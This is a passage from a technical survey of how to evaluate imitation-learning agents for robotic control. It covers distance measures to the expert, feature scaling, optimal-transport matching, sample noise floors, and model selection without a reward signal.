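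*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that the 2024 guarantee requires a closeness that a learner can't achieve when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuous range of actions. A policy that always applies a torque of 0.501 is practically the same as one that always applies 0.500, but the total variation distance between them is 1.

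There are systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with episode length. The recordings of the expert fit two possible systems, and the corrections that keep one stable make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem if it can't practise in the environment.

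These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's policy keeps the system stable. In their simulations, action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, helped. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit to predicting actions from earlier states, since a policy that did this without chunking reduced compounding by the same amount. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) instead round the actions to a finite set of values. They prove that the rounding error grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the policy is sufficiently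 smooth.

Another option is to measure the gap between actions with the Wasserstein distance, so that 0.501 counts as close to 0.500. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) derives a bound of this kind, but the bound requires that an action's long-run value, not just its immediate reward, change gradually as the action changes. Fan and Ramadge consider this assumption unlikely to hold in general, because a slight push to a robot's leg can decide whether the robot falls. The bound on occupancy measures doesn't need the assumption, because the agent's own runs already include any falls.

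### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds only in the environment where the runs took place. For example, an agent that matches the expert perfectly in the original PointMaze could still run into the wall after someone moves it.

The guarantee also covers only the average of a return that adds up step by step. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that matching occupancy doesn't ensure that the agent takes the same risks as the expert. Suppose a driver passes two junctions on each trip and tosses one coin beforehand to decide whether to take the fast road at both or the slow road at both. An agent instead tosses a new coin at each junction. Both take the fast road half the time at each junction, so their occupancy measures are identical. If a fast road is worth 1 point and a slow road 0, both average 1 point per trip, but the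 driver always gets 0 or 2, while the agent gets 1 on half its trips. The same problem can arise when an evaluator pools recordings from people with different styles.

Episodes that end early can also make the distance misleadingly small. Suppose a walker copies the expert's gait perfectly until it falls halfway through every episode. If the evaluator pools only the recorded steps, the two distributions can look almost the same, even though the walker earns half the expert's return. Filling the missing steps with an absorbing state, as Kostrikov and colleagues did in training, raises the total variation distance to about 0.5.

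A small distance only gives a guarantee for rewards that depend on what the evaluator recorded. If a driver slows down for sirens but the recordings contain only speed and position, an agent that slows down equally often at random moments can match them perfectly and still get in the way of ambulances. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes the same obstacle in training, where a learner can't evaluate the functions it is supposed to match if the expert acts on information the learner can't see. Even with the right recordings, the bounds apply to the true occupancy measures, which an evaluator has to estimate from a limited number of runs.

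## How to compute the distance to the expert

An evaluator can estimate the distance from recordings of the expert and the agent as follows:

1. Hold out some demonstrations before training the agent.
2. Run the finished agent from the same starting conditions as the held-out demonstrations, for the same number of steps.
3. Choose which features of the states and actions to compare.
4. Put the features on a common scale.
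5. Choose a distance.
6. Estimate it from the recordings.
7. Measure the same distance between two halves of the expert's own recordings. This is the noise floor, the best score an agent can expect.
8. Report how much the result varies.

Holding out demonstrations keeps memorisation from counting as imitation. An agent that replayed its training demonstrations would be at distance 0 from them, even if it coped badly with new starting positions. Matching the agent's starting conditions to the expert's matters when they vary between episodes. In the simulated door task, the door moves between episodes, so an agent tested with doors on the left would look different from an expert recorded with doors on the right, even if both opened them the same way. If episodes can end early, the evaluator should also add the absorbing state described earlier, or the distance will not account for falls.

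### Choosing and scaling the features

Suppose an evaluator compares two features of a walking robot: its speed and its sideways position on a path. Agent X is always 1 metre per second too fast but keeps to the right position. Agent Y walks at the right speed but 0.5 metres too far to the left. Changing the unit of position from metres to centimetres reverses their ranking:

| Scale | Agent X | Agent Y | Closer to the expert |
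|---|---|---|---|
| Position in metres | 1 | 0.5 | Y |
| Position in centimetres | 1 | 50 | X |
| Standardised, expert keeps to a line | 2 | 5 | X |
| Standardised, expert wanders | 2 | 0.5 | Y |

The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by dividing it by its standard deviation in the expert's recordings. In the last two rows, the standard deviation of the expert's speed is 0.5 metres per second. That of its position is 0.1 metres if it keeps to a line and 1 metre if it wanders. The ranking still changes, but now because the expert behaves differently rather than because the units changed. The same divisors, taken from the expert's data alone, must be used for every agent, or the scores won't be comparable.

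Dadashi and colleagues used this standardised distance to train agents. When they used unscaled features instead, performance dropped significantly on every task except Hopper.

Standardising gives more weight to features the expert holds steadier, even though these aren't always important. If the expert's hip height has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, an agent whose hips are 1 centimetre below the expert's average is 10 standard deviations away. A feature that never changes has a standard deviation of 0, so dividing by it is impossible. One solution is to set a minimum divisor for each feature, such as the smallest difference that would matter.

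The distance also depends on how many features describe the state and how many describe the action. On Humanoid, Kim and Park count 376 numbers in the state and 17 in the action. Actions make up only about 4% of these features, so if all features have equal weight, two agents that apply very different torques can look nearly alike. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, recommend physical or goal-related quantities where they are available, such as task coordinates and safety margins.

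Some papers use the cosine distance, which compares only the direction of two lists of numbers. Doubling every number in a state gives a new state at cosine distance 0 from the original, so the cosine distance can hide differences in size, such as when the agent's gait has the same pattern as the expert's but larger movements.

Pixels are a poor basis for measuring the distance between images because a slight shift of the camera can change more of them than opening a door does. For a version of the door task with only video, Dadashi and colleagues trained a network to turn each 84-by-84 image into 32 numbers, and measured the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their 32-number codes. The training method lines up frames that show the same stage of the task in different videos. They trained on 20 human demonstrations and used five others to choose the network that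 best kept the frames in order. The chosen network scored 0.91 on those five videos, where 1 is a perfect score.

Agents trained on this distance consistently opened the door, so it was good enough to learn from. But the network learned only from the demonstrators' videos, so its distances may be wrong for unfamiliar failures. An evaluator can check this by recording a few deliberately bad runs and confirming that their distance to the expert is large.

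### Matching the agent's states to the expert's

The Wasserstein distance depends on a matching between the two sets of recordings. Dadashi and colleagues, for example, used one kind of matching to train agents with their algorithm, Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), and another to score them.

Each of the agent's $T$ state-action pairs has probability $1/T$, and each of the expert's $D$ pairs has room for $1/D$. Optimal matching moves all the agent's probability to the expert's pairs so that the average distance moved is as small as possible. Greedy matching takes the agent's pairs in the order they occur and moves each one's probability to the nearest expert pair that still has room.

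Dadashi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three agent states and three expert states on a line, where greedy matching costs 7 and optimal matching costs 5. The following positions give the same totals:

| Agent's state, in order | Greedy match | Cost | Optimal match | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **7** | | **5** |

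When the agent reaches 0, greedy matching pairs it with the nearest free expert state, which is 1. The agent then reaches 3, and the only expert state left is 5 units away. Optimal matching avoids this by pairing the second agent state with a slightly more distant expert state, but that requires knowing where the agent will go next. Since each state has probability 1/3, the Wasserstein distance is 5/3, or 1.67.

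Greedy matching needs only the steps so far, so PWIL can compute a cost $c_i$ at every step and turn it into a reward while the episode is still running:

$$r_i = 5\exp\!\left(-\frac{5T}{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|+|\mathcal A|}}\,c_i\right),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of features in the state and the action. Greedy matching is a valid way to move the probability, just not always the cheapest, so its total cost can never be lower than the Wasserstein distance. Lowering the greedy cost therefore lowers a ceiling on the distance. Unlike adversarial methods, PWIL doesn't have to train a classifier alongside the policy.

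Each expert pair can accept only a limited amount of probability and is removed once it is full, which forces the agent to cover the expert's whole range. When Dadashi and colleagues removed this limit, performance fell significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

For scoring, they computed the optimal matching with an exact solver after the episode ended. Other evaluators should do the same, because the result of greedy matching depends on the order in which the agent visits its states. If the agent in the table had gone to 3, then 0, then 10, greedy matching would have given 5 instead of 7.

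### What the experiments found

Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL on Reacher and five locomotion tasks, with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations and ten training runs for each setting. The baseline was Kostrikov and colleagues' adversarial method with the absorbing state. With 11 demonstrations, PWIL finished closer to the expert than the baseline on four of the six tasks, about equally close on HalfCheetah and further on Reacher.

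These results favour PWIL, but it had an advantage because its reward is derived from an upper bound on the same distance that Dadashi and colleagues used for scoring. They acknowledge that its lower distances are unsurprising. The Humanoid comparison is also one-sided because the baseline barely worked there. Only seven of the 729 settings they tried for it gave an average return above 1,000, and an agent can earn far more than 1,000 by standing still.

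A method trained to minimise one distance doesn't always score best on a similar one. Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, trained agents to minimise a smoothed transport distance between learned features. They scored several methods by a smoothed transport distance that used a fixed cosine distance on the raw states and actions. Their method usually came first on HalfCheetah and Ant, but AIRL was closer to the expert on Walker2d with every amount of data and on Hopper with all but the largest amount. Scoring agents by a distance that none of them trained on is a simple way to reduce the advantage a method gets from training on the evaluation distance, but it won't remove that advantage if the training and evaluation distances are closely related.

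### Is optimal transport necessary?

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Is Optimal Transport Necessary for Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, tested two ways to turn demonstrations into rewards that are simpler than optimal transport. The first gives each agent state a higher reward the closer it is to the nearest expert state, and any number of agent states can match the same expert state. The second cuts the demonstration into consecutive segments, one for each step of the agent's episode, and compares each agent state only with its own segment.

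They compared these rewards with ordinary optimal transport and with a version that matches states only if they occur at similar times. The tests covered 32 benchmarks, of which 23 were offline, meaning that the agent learned from fixed recordings. In the other nine, a simulated robot arm learned online, by practising. The table gives average scores for the nine offline locomotion datasets, under two reinforcement learning algorithms, and average success rates for the nine online tasks:

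| Setting | Optimal transport | Transport with a time window | Nearest expert state | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline locomotion, IQL | 74 | 77 | 75 | 79 |
| Offline locomotion, ReBRAC | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Online robot arm | 44% | 50% | 0% | 46% |

In offline training, the nearest-state reward did about as well as optimal transport, and all four methods performed almost equally with a well-tuned ReBRAC. In online training, the nearest-state reward failed on every task. Dong and colleagues suggest that it rewards the agent too much for being near an expert state from the wrong stage of the task, such as the starting position. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, which probably gives them less opportunity to exploit this flaw.

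So optimal transport often isn't necessary for producing a training reward, but that doesn't mean an evaluator can score agents by the distance from their states to the nearest expert states. An agent that stood still in one of the expert's states would get a perfect score of 0. Optimal transport would give it a worse score, because every expert state has to receive its share of the probability. The nearest-state distance measures only whether the agent's states are typical of the expert's, so it is closer to density, one of two scores discussed in a later section.

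Dong and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 20 in the offline tests. With more demonstrations, scores fell for the two rewards that ignore time but not for the two that use it.

### When the order of events matters

Pooling all the states into one distribution discards their order, so an agent can visit the expert's states in reverse order and still match perfectly. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct route goes clockwise round a set of subgoals. An agent that goes anticlockwise gets the same transport reward, even if it starts from the same place as the expert.

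The simplest correction is to compare pairs of consecutive states instead of single ones. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, by Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, does this when training agents from observations alone. A clockwise step and an anticlockwise step between the same two places are then different points. Including velocities in the state has a similar effect. This is probably enough for walking, where the same short cycle repeats, but it can't detect whether a robot assembled parts in the wrong order if each movement was right.

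Stricter methods line up the two recordings in time, and Huey and colleagues show how two of them fail. Dynamic time warping allows either recording to pause but never to go backwards, so an agent can wait at an early subgoal for most of the episode without penalty. Transport with a time window matches states only if they occur at similar times. If the demonstrator paused before starting, an agent that starts immediately is penalised. A slow agent that never finishes the task can then score better than one that does.

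ORCA (ordered coverage alignment) measures whether the agent has reached the demonstration's frames in the right order, at any speed. Let $P_{t,j}$ be how closely the agent's state at time $t$ resembles frame $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, the coverage of the first $j$ frames is the larger of its value at the previous step and $P_{t,j}$ times the current coverage of the first $j-1$ frames.

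ORCA gives the agent credit for frame $j$ of the demonstration only in proportion to how well the agent has covered the earlier frames, and the agent keeps that credit afterwards. When the demonstrations were not aligned in time with the agent, training on ORCA gave an average normalised return of 0.50 on simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.11 for the best method that matches individual frames. ORCA suits tasks with a definite sequence. It would be too strict for walking, where it is fine for the agent to start on the opposite foot from the expert.

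### Other distances and how they fail

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is hard to use on recordings because it is infinite when the two sets share no states. An evaluator can replace each recorded state with a narrow distribution around it so that the two sets overlap, but the score then depends on the width chosen.

Kernel distances have a similar weakness. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), introduced in the previous section, takes three averages of a similarity score $k$ over pairs of recorded points:

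$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}k(\text{agent},\text{agent})+\operatorname{avg}k(\text{expert},\text{expert})-2\operatorname{avg}k(\text{agent},\text{expert}).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma)$, the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. Suppose the expert always stays in one state, one agent is always 1 unit away from it, and another is always 3 units away:

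| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | MMD² for agent at 1 | MMD² for agent at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

If the bandwidth is too small, every agent that misses the expert's states gets the same score. If it is very large, the score depends almost entirely on the difference between the averages, as it does with a linear kernel. Kim and Park add two kernels, one with its bandwidth set to the median squared distance between pairs of expert points, and the other with its bandwidth set to the median when points from the untrained policy are included. Recalculating a bandwidth for each agent changes the measure every time, so it is better to fix it from the expert's recordings.

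Sinkhorn transport solves large matching problems faster by adding a penalty that smooths the matching, spreading each point's probability over several destinations. Zhu and colleagues report that exact solvers take time proportional to $N^3\log N$ for $N$ points on each side, while one pass of the Sinkhorn algorithm takes time proportional to $N^2$. Chang and colleagues note that the Sinkhorn distance is an upper bound on the exact distance, and that it tightens as the smoothing decreases. In their experiments, this bound was tighter than PWIL's greedy bound.

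The smoothing also creates a bias. For example, suppose the expert spends equal time at 0, 1 and 2. One agent does exactly the same, and another never leaves 1.

| Distance to the expert | Perfect copy | Stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transport | 0 | 0.67 |
| Sinkhorn, with maximum smoothing | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Sinkhorn, corrected | 0 | 0.22 |

With maximum smoothing, every agent point sends equal shares to all the expert points. Even a perfect copy then has a positive distance, and the stuck agent wins because it is never far from anything. The correction in the last row is the Sinkhorn divergence,

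$$S(A,E)=W_\varepsilon(A,E)-\tfrac12W_\varepsilon(A,A)-\tfrac12W_\varepsilon(E,E),$$

where $W_\varepsilon$ is the smoothed cost, $A$ the agent's sample and $E$ the expert's. It subtracts the cost of matching each sample with itself. Zhu and colleagues note that many papers leave this correction out. They also advise setting the smoothing on the same scale as typical distances between points, since too little makes the algorithm slow and numerically fragile.

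A classifier test trains a model to tell the agent's recordings from the expert's, then measures its accuracy on new ones. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy means the classifier can't tell them apart. An accuracy of 60% indicates a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error, because the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$.

The test is easy to explain, but a weak classifier may miss real differences, and a strong one can reach 100% accuracy on differences that don't matter. If the expert walks at exactly 2 metres per second, a strong classifier will perfectly distinguish it from an agent that walks at 1.95 and from one that stands still, so both agents get the same score. Kim and Park argue that the classifier's estimate of the divergence isn't a meaningful measure of progress during training, whereas MMD is.

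### Why the estimate needs so many samples

The Wasserstein distance works without overlap, but it is hard to estimate when there are many features. In three or more dimensions, the error from $n$ independent samples can be of order $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. To see why, imagine $n$ expert states spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. Each has a share of the volume equal to $1/n$, which is a small cube with sides of length $n^{-1/d}$. A new state from the same expert will typically be about that far from the nearest recorded one:

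| Number of features | 1,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 23 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Walker2d has a 17-dimensional state and a 6-dimensional action, so each state-action pair has 23 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a thousand times more data would reduce the error by only about a quarter.

Real recordings aren't usually this bad, because the joints of a walking figure move together and repeat the same cycle, so its states lie near a loop instead of filling all 23 dimensions. But the rate assumes independent samples, and successive steps of an episode are nearly identical, so ten episodes of 1,000 steps hold much less information than 10,000 independent states.

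The best remedy is to compare fewer features, chosen because they matter for the task. Another is to compare the features one at a time. For a single feature, sorting two equal-sized sets of values and pairing them in order gives the optimal matching. This approach is fast and needs far fewer samples, but it misses relationships between features, such as whether the left leg moves forward when the right one moves back.

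As a compromise, sliced Wasserstein distances project the data onto many random directions, compute a one-dimensional distance along each and average the results. Each projection combines features, so the score can detect some relationships between them that separate comparisons miss. But a difference in just one of 23 features has little effect along most directions, so it can be hard to notice in the average.

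### Comparing the result with the noise floor

Because of this sampling error, a perfect imitator will almost never score 0. The evaluator can conclude little from a distance of 0.9 without knowing the typical distance between two samples of the expert's own behaviour.

For instance, an evaluator with 20 held-out demonstrations could split them at random into two groups of ten, compute the distance between the groups, and repeat this for 100 splits. Suppose the distance averages 0.50 and is below 0.58 in 95 of the splits. The evaluator then compares ten of the agent's runs with ten demonstrations, again over many random draws. An agent that averages 0.55 is within the range of the expert's own variation, while one that averages 0.90 is clearly different from the expert.

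The sample sizes must be the same in both comparisons. If the agent had 100 runs instead of ten, its distance would tend to be lower for that reason alone. The evaluator should also split the data by whole episodes, because splitting by individual steps would put nearly identical steps from the same episode in both halves and make the noise floor much too low.

Dadashi and colleagues don't report a noise floor for PWIL. Their results show which method came closer to the expert, but not how much of the remaining distance was sampling error.

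An agent can also score below the floor without being a better imitator. With many independent features and few recordings, two expert states are typically about 1.41 times as far from each other as either is from the expert's average. So if an agent frozen in the average pose scores 1, two samples of the expert score about 1.41 against each other. Smoothed transport has the same problem, which is why the stuck agent scored better than the perfect copy.

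Splitting the agent's runs as well reveals the problem, because the distance between the frozen agent's two halves is 0. The correction from the Sinkhorn divergence also works here. It takes the distance between the two sides and subtracts half the distance between each side's own halves. The frozen agent then scores $1-0-0.71=0.29$, and a second sample of the expert scores $1.41-0.71-0.71$, which is 0 apart from rounding.

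The last step is to report how much the scores vary. On Humanoid with eight demonstrations, Papagiannis and Li found that behavioural cloning had the lowest distance, at 0.336, followed by their method at 0.379. But the standard deviations over the test episodes were 0.089 for cloning and 0.296 for their method, so a gap of 0.043 is weak grounds for ranking one above the other. The returns were much further apart, at 1,462 for cloning and 4,456 for their method.

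Early falls may explain part of this disagreement. The clone earned 5 points per step for staying up, so a return of 1,462 suggests that it lasted about 300 steps on average. If the recordings stopped when it fell, the distance to the expert reflected only the part of the episode that went well.

For a single finished agent, the only other thing to report is the variation between its episodes and between random splits. For a training method, the evaluator also needs several separately trained agents, since the same method can produce a good walker on one run and a poor one on the next. Dadashi and colleagues trained ten agents per setting and tested each on ten episodes, which gives ten independent results for the method, not 100.

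## Choosing an agent when no reward is available

Developers usually train dozens of agents with different settings, such as the learning rate or the size of the network, and save copies of each, called checkpoints, during training. They then have to pick one. Imitation researchers usually run every candidate and keep the one with the highest return, even though the imitation method itself has to work without the reward.

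### How the hidden reward gets into published results

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) describes this kind of search. For each combination of settings, the researchers tested the agent at ten points in training, with ten runs each time, and kept the highest average reward. A search program then looked for the settings that maximised this number, so the reward determined both the settings and the stopping point. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) call it impractical to rely on the reward in this way, but their main results use it to pick the model.

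In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) object to choosing settings by the agent's return, because a developer who had the reward could train on it and wouldn't need imitation. A developer without the reward can't choose settings by return, which can help a lot. If only one of 25 settings produces a walker that stays up, picking by return finds it every time, while picking at random finds it 4% of the time.

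Researchers could reply that they tune on a benchmark so that others can reuse the settings on tasks without a reward. They could add that people can often see whether a robot opened a door, even if nobody can write a reward for opening it well. Hussenot and colleagues accept that such success signals exist, but focus on tasks where the signal is missing, costs too much or could bias the choice. They directly tested whether settings can be reused on other tasks.

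### A test with simulated practitioners

The study covered five locomotion tasks, including Walker2d and Humanoid, and four tasks for the simulated hand (pen, door, hammer and moving an object). Hussenot and colleagues used behavioural cloning, an adversarial method and PWIL, which rewards agents through greedy matching. For each algorithm and task, they trained 500 agents, from 100 random combinations of settings in each of five repetitions, for a total of more than 10,000 agents.

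They then simulated a practitioner who couldn't see the reward. The practitioner drew 25 of the 100 combinations and picked the finished agent that scored best on a substitute measure. The researchers looked up that agent's return only afterwards. They repeated this 100 times for each measure.

The simplest substitute for reward was action error, the average squared difference between the agent's actions and the expert's in the states the expert visited. Computing it requires no new runs. The second substitute was the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations, estimated with smoothed optimal transport on standardised features.

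The third was a learned novelty score. It uses two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to predict the first network's output on the expert's states. The prediction is good on states like the expert's and usually poor elsewhere, so a large error suggests that the agent has reached a state unlike the expert's. Like the distance to the nearest expert state, this score doesn't measure whether the agent covers the full range of the expert's states.

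The last substitute was the method's own learned reward, added up over an episode. Cloning doesn't learn a reward, so only the other two algorithms could use it.

### State distance chose best

Choosing agents by state distance worked best for all three algorithms. When the simulated practitioner used it to choose both the algorithm and the settings, the chosen agents scored about as well as the expert on both the locomotion and hand tasks. Agents chosen by action error did worse, although they still reached at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of algorithm and task. Selecting by action error also tended to favour cloned agents even when another algorithm had produced better ones, probably because cloning minimises action error directly. The novelty score worked well on locomotion, though not as well as state distance, and worked less well on the hand tasks, where starting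 positions vary more.

The learned reward was usually worse than action error, and about equal to it only for PWIL on the locomotion tasks. The three reward formulas given earlier, which were among the settings that varied, show the problem for the adversarial method. A perfect classifier can't distinguish a perfect copy from the expert, so it gives $D = 0.5$ at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the copy would get a total reward of about 693, −693 or 0, depending on the formula. A classifier that had learned nothing would also give $D = 0.5$ everywhere, so a bad agent could get the same total as the perfect copy.

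Chiang and colleagues found a partial remedy for their own method, which rewards the agent for reaching states from which it could move to one of the expert's states. They divide the agent's total learned reward by the total the same network gives the expert's demonstration. On five locomotion tasks, this ratio rose and fell with the true return during training, while the undivided total often didn't. Dividing wouldn't help with the untrained classifier above, because every agent that lasted as long as the expert would get a ratio of 1.

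On the hand tasks, each algorithm did much better when Hussenot and colleagues picked its settings by return than by any substitute. They conclude that the usual practice of picking settings by return can considerably overstate the performance a practitioner would get without a reward. This is compatible with the good result for state distance, because in that case the practitioner could also switch to whichever algorithm suited the task.

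State distance also worked well for deciding when to stop training. Choosing among partly trained agents as well as finished ones almost always helped, unless the finished agents had already nearly solved the task. Measuring distance to the training demonstrations or to held-out ones made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest training on all of them. But their held-out sets had only five trajectories each, compared with 11 or 20 for training, and a smaller sample gives a noisier distance. Holding some demonstrations out is still safer when the distance is used as a final score rather than to choose between candidates.

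Reusing settings from other tasks worked less well than choosing them by state distance on the task itself. The results improved as the number of tuning tasks grew, but state distance still did better even when the settings came from all the other tasks in the same group. Cloning's settings carried over best. With reuse, however, the developer doesn't have to train a new batch of agents for every task.

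### Why some agents beat their expert

When Hussenot and colleagues chose agents by their return, all three algorithms matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Behavioural cloning did significantly better than the expert at turning the pen. This is odd, because an algorithm that only copies the expert has no reason to outperform it. Hussenot and colleagues attribute the result to choosing agents by return.

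Suppose that 25 imitators each differ from the expert in small random ways, and that their average reward equals the expert's, with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of the 25 will typically score about 10% above the expert. Part of that lead may be luck in the test episodes, which would disappear if the researchers ran the same agent again. The rest is real, but it comes from copying errors that happened to increase the reward. Choosing by state distance does not favour such errors, because any departure from the expert's states worsens the agent's score.

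### What the study leaves open

Hussenot and colleagues used only synthetic experts. They trained the locomotion experts on the tasks' own rewards and took the hand demonstrations from D4RL's expert datasets. An expert trained on a reward usually behaves almost optimally under that reward, so most departures from its behaviour lower the return. State distance and return should therefore agree, and in this study they did.

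When the expert is a person, the agent that copies them most closely may not be the one with the highest return. On Orsini and colleagues' door task, the best agents earned far more reward than the human operator, so a measure that correctly picked the closest copy of that operator would look like a failure if graded by return. Hussenot and colleagues' study is good evidence that state distance can replace return when the demonstrator is a strong synthetic expert, but it doesn't establish which measure best identifies a faithful copy of a person. They leave imperfect demonstrators, partly hidden states and camera images to later work.

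### Choosing without running the agent

Measuring state distance requires running every candidate. Comparing 25 settings, with 20 checkpoints per setting and ten episodes per checkpoint, takes 5,000 episodes. That is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot arm, at 30 seconds per episode, it would take about 42 hours, not counting the time needed to put objects back between episodes.

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, a paper from November, propose a score that needs only a fixed set of successful recordings. At each recorded moment, the policy receives what the robot observed and predicts the next few actions. The size of its error, $\delta_t$, is then compared with a threshold, $\eta_t$, based on how much the recorded actions differ from one another in similar situations. The threshold is tight where a robot has to line up a lid and loose where it moves through empty space. If all the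 actions form a single group, the score for a recording of $T$ steps is

$$S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{u=1}^{t}w_u,\qquad w_u=\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\ \delta_u/\eta_u-1)\big).$$

An error within the threshold costs nothing. A larger one lowers the score for that step and for every later step, because a robot that has made a bad mistake may never reach the situations in the rest of the recording. Here are three policies on a recording of 100 steps, with errors measured in multiples of the threshold:

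| Policy's errors | Average squared error | RACE score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every step | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 at step 21, otherwise none | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4 at step 81, otherwise none | 0.16 | 0.81 |

The two policies that make a serious mistake score better on average error, while the one that is always slightly off scores better on RACE. The last row also shows a weakness, because dropping a cup near the end receives a much smaller penalty than dropping it near the start, even though both ruin the task.

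Kim and colleagues tested the score on eight simulated two-armed tasks. They trained ten policies per task, saved 12 checkpoints of each, and measured every checkpoint's real success rate over 200 runs. With ten held-out demonstrations, the results were:

| Measure | Rank correlation with success | Picked the best checkpoint | Success lost, as share of the best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 8% |
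| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 25% | 15% |
| Training loss on held-out data | 0.52 | 31% | 24% |
| Action error | −0.22 | 0% | 50% |

The off-manifold norm, from *Much Ado About Noising*, measures how much of a predicted action lies outside the range spanned by the expert's actions in similar states. The averages hide large differences between tasks. Held-out loss ranked checkpoints almost perfectly on one task (correlation 0.97) and in nearly reverse order on another (−0.89). RACE wasn't always the best measure, but its correlation was at least 0.59 on every task.

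A second experiment supports the idea behind the score. Kim and colleagues added noise to a trained policy, either lightly throughout the task or heavily while the robot aligned a box lid. Action error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. The light noise lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1%, while the heavy noise lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and the RACE score by 53%.

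They also ran 1,800 trials on a real arm, with demonstrations from human operators. RACE's rankings agreed with success for both types of policy they tried, whereas held-out loss and action error reversed the order for one type. These trials used 30 held-out demonstrations per task, more than the 20 task-specific ones used for training, so a developer with little data would face a hard choice between using it for training and for evaluation. In simulation, RACE's average correlation was 0.80 when its settings were tuned to each task and 0.69 when tasks shared the same settings. The lower figure is the safer guide for a new task, because tuning the settings by how well RACE predicts success would require the success signal that is assumed to be unavailable.

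Another way to improve on plain action error is to count only the moments that matter. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to mark these moments in each recording, such as when the robot grasps or inserts an object. Its measure also allows for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, the measure's rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. A perfect correlation would be −1, since lower error should mean higher success.

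### What recordings can't reveal

All of these measures judge the policy in situations the demonstrator reached, which can be badly misleading. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared held-out error with the results of 930 trials in which a real robot arm had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The type of policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. Part of the mismatch arose because the study scored different policies over different numbers of steps, but the main problem was that the arm never moved in 96% of those trials.

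Held-out demonstrations can't show an arm that stays still indefinitely, because the person always moved eventually. Testing on them can even favour an agent that fails this way, since many recordings began with the arm at rest, and in those frames the correct prediction is to keep still. When Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, while held-out error got slightly worse.

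Cowling tested ordinary loss and action error, not RACE, but RACE could also fail to detect a policy that never starts moving. Such a policy would match the idle opening, and the later frames don't test whether it can start because the arm is already moving. Kim and colleagues found that pauses in the recordings barely affected RACE's rankings, but this doesn't show whether RACE detects policies that freeze. They acknowledge that the score can't establish whether a policy would recover from an error, or what it would do in states that only its own actions lead to.

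Held-out error still has uses. For one of Cowling's policies, held-out error predicted success well among trials in which the arm started, with a correlation of −0.81. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) used held-out loss instead of success rates to choose which recordings to train on, and the resulting policy was only marginally less successful on a simulated pick-and-place task.

State distance would expose a frozen arm after a few runs, since the agent would always be at the rest pose. Kim and colleagues didn't include such a distance in their comparison, so their results don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by not running the policy. They also graded every measure by task success. RACE is designed to give no credit for closer imitation within the threshold, so it can't distinguish a faithful copy from a looser one that also finishes the task.

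A developer can use RACE to shortlist checkpoints and then run only those. In the simulated tasks, RACE's top five of 12 checkpoints included the best one 95% of the time. After running those five, the developer could choose between them by state distance if the aim is to match the demonstrator, or by success rate if the aim is to complete the task.

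## Demonstrators with different styles: how pooled statistics can mislead

Selecting agents by state distance yielded good ones when the recordings came from a single synthetic expert. Human recordings often come from several people, and evaluators usually pool them. An agent can match the pooled statistics perfectly and still do things that none of those people did.

### Two experts, two choices

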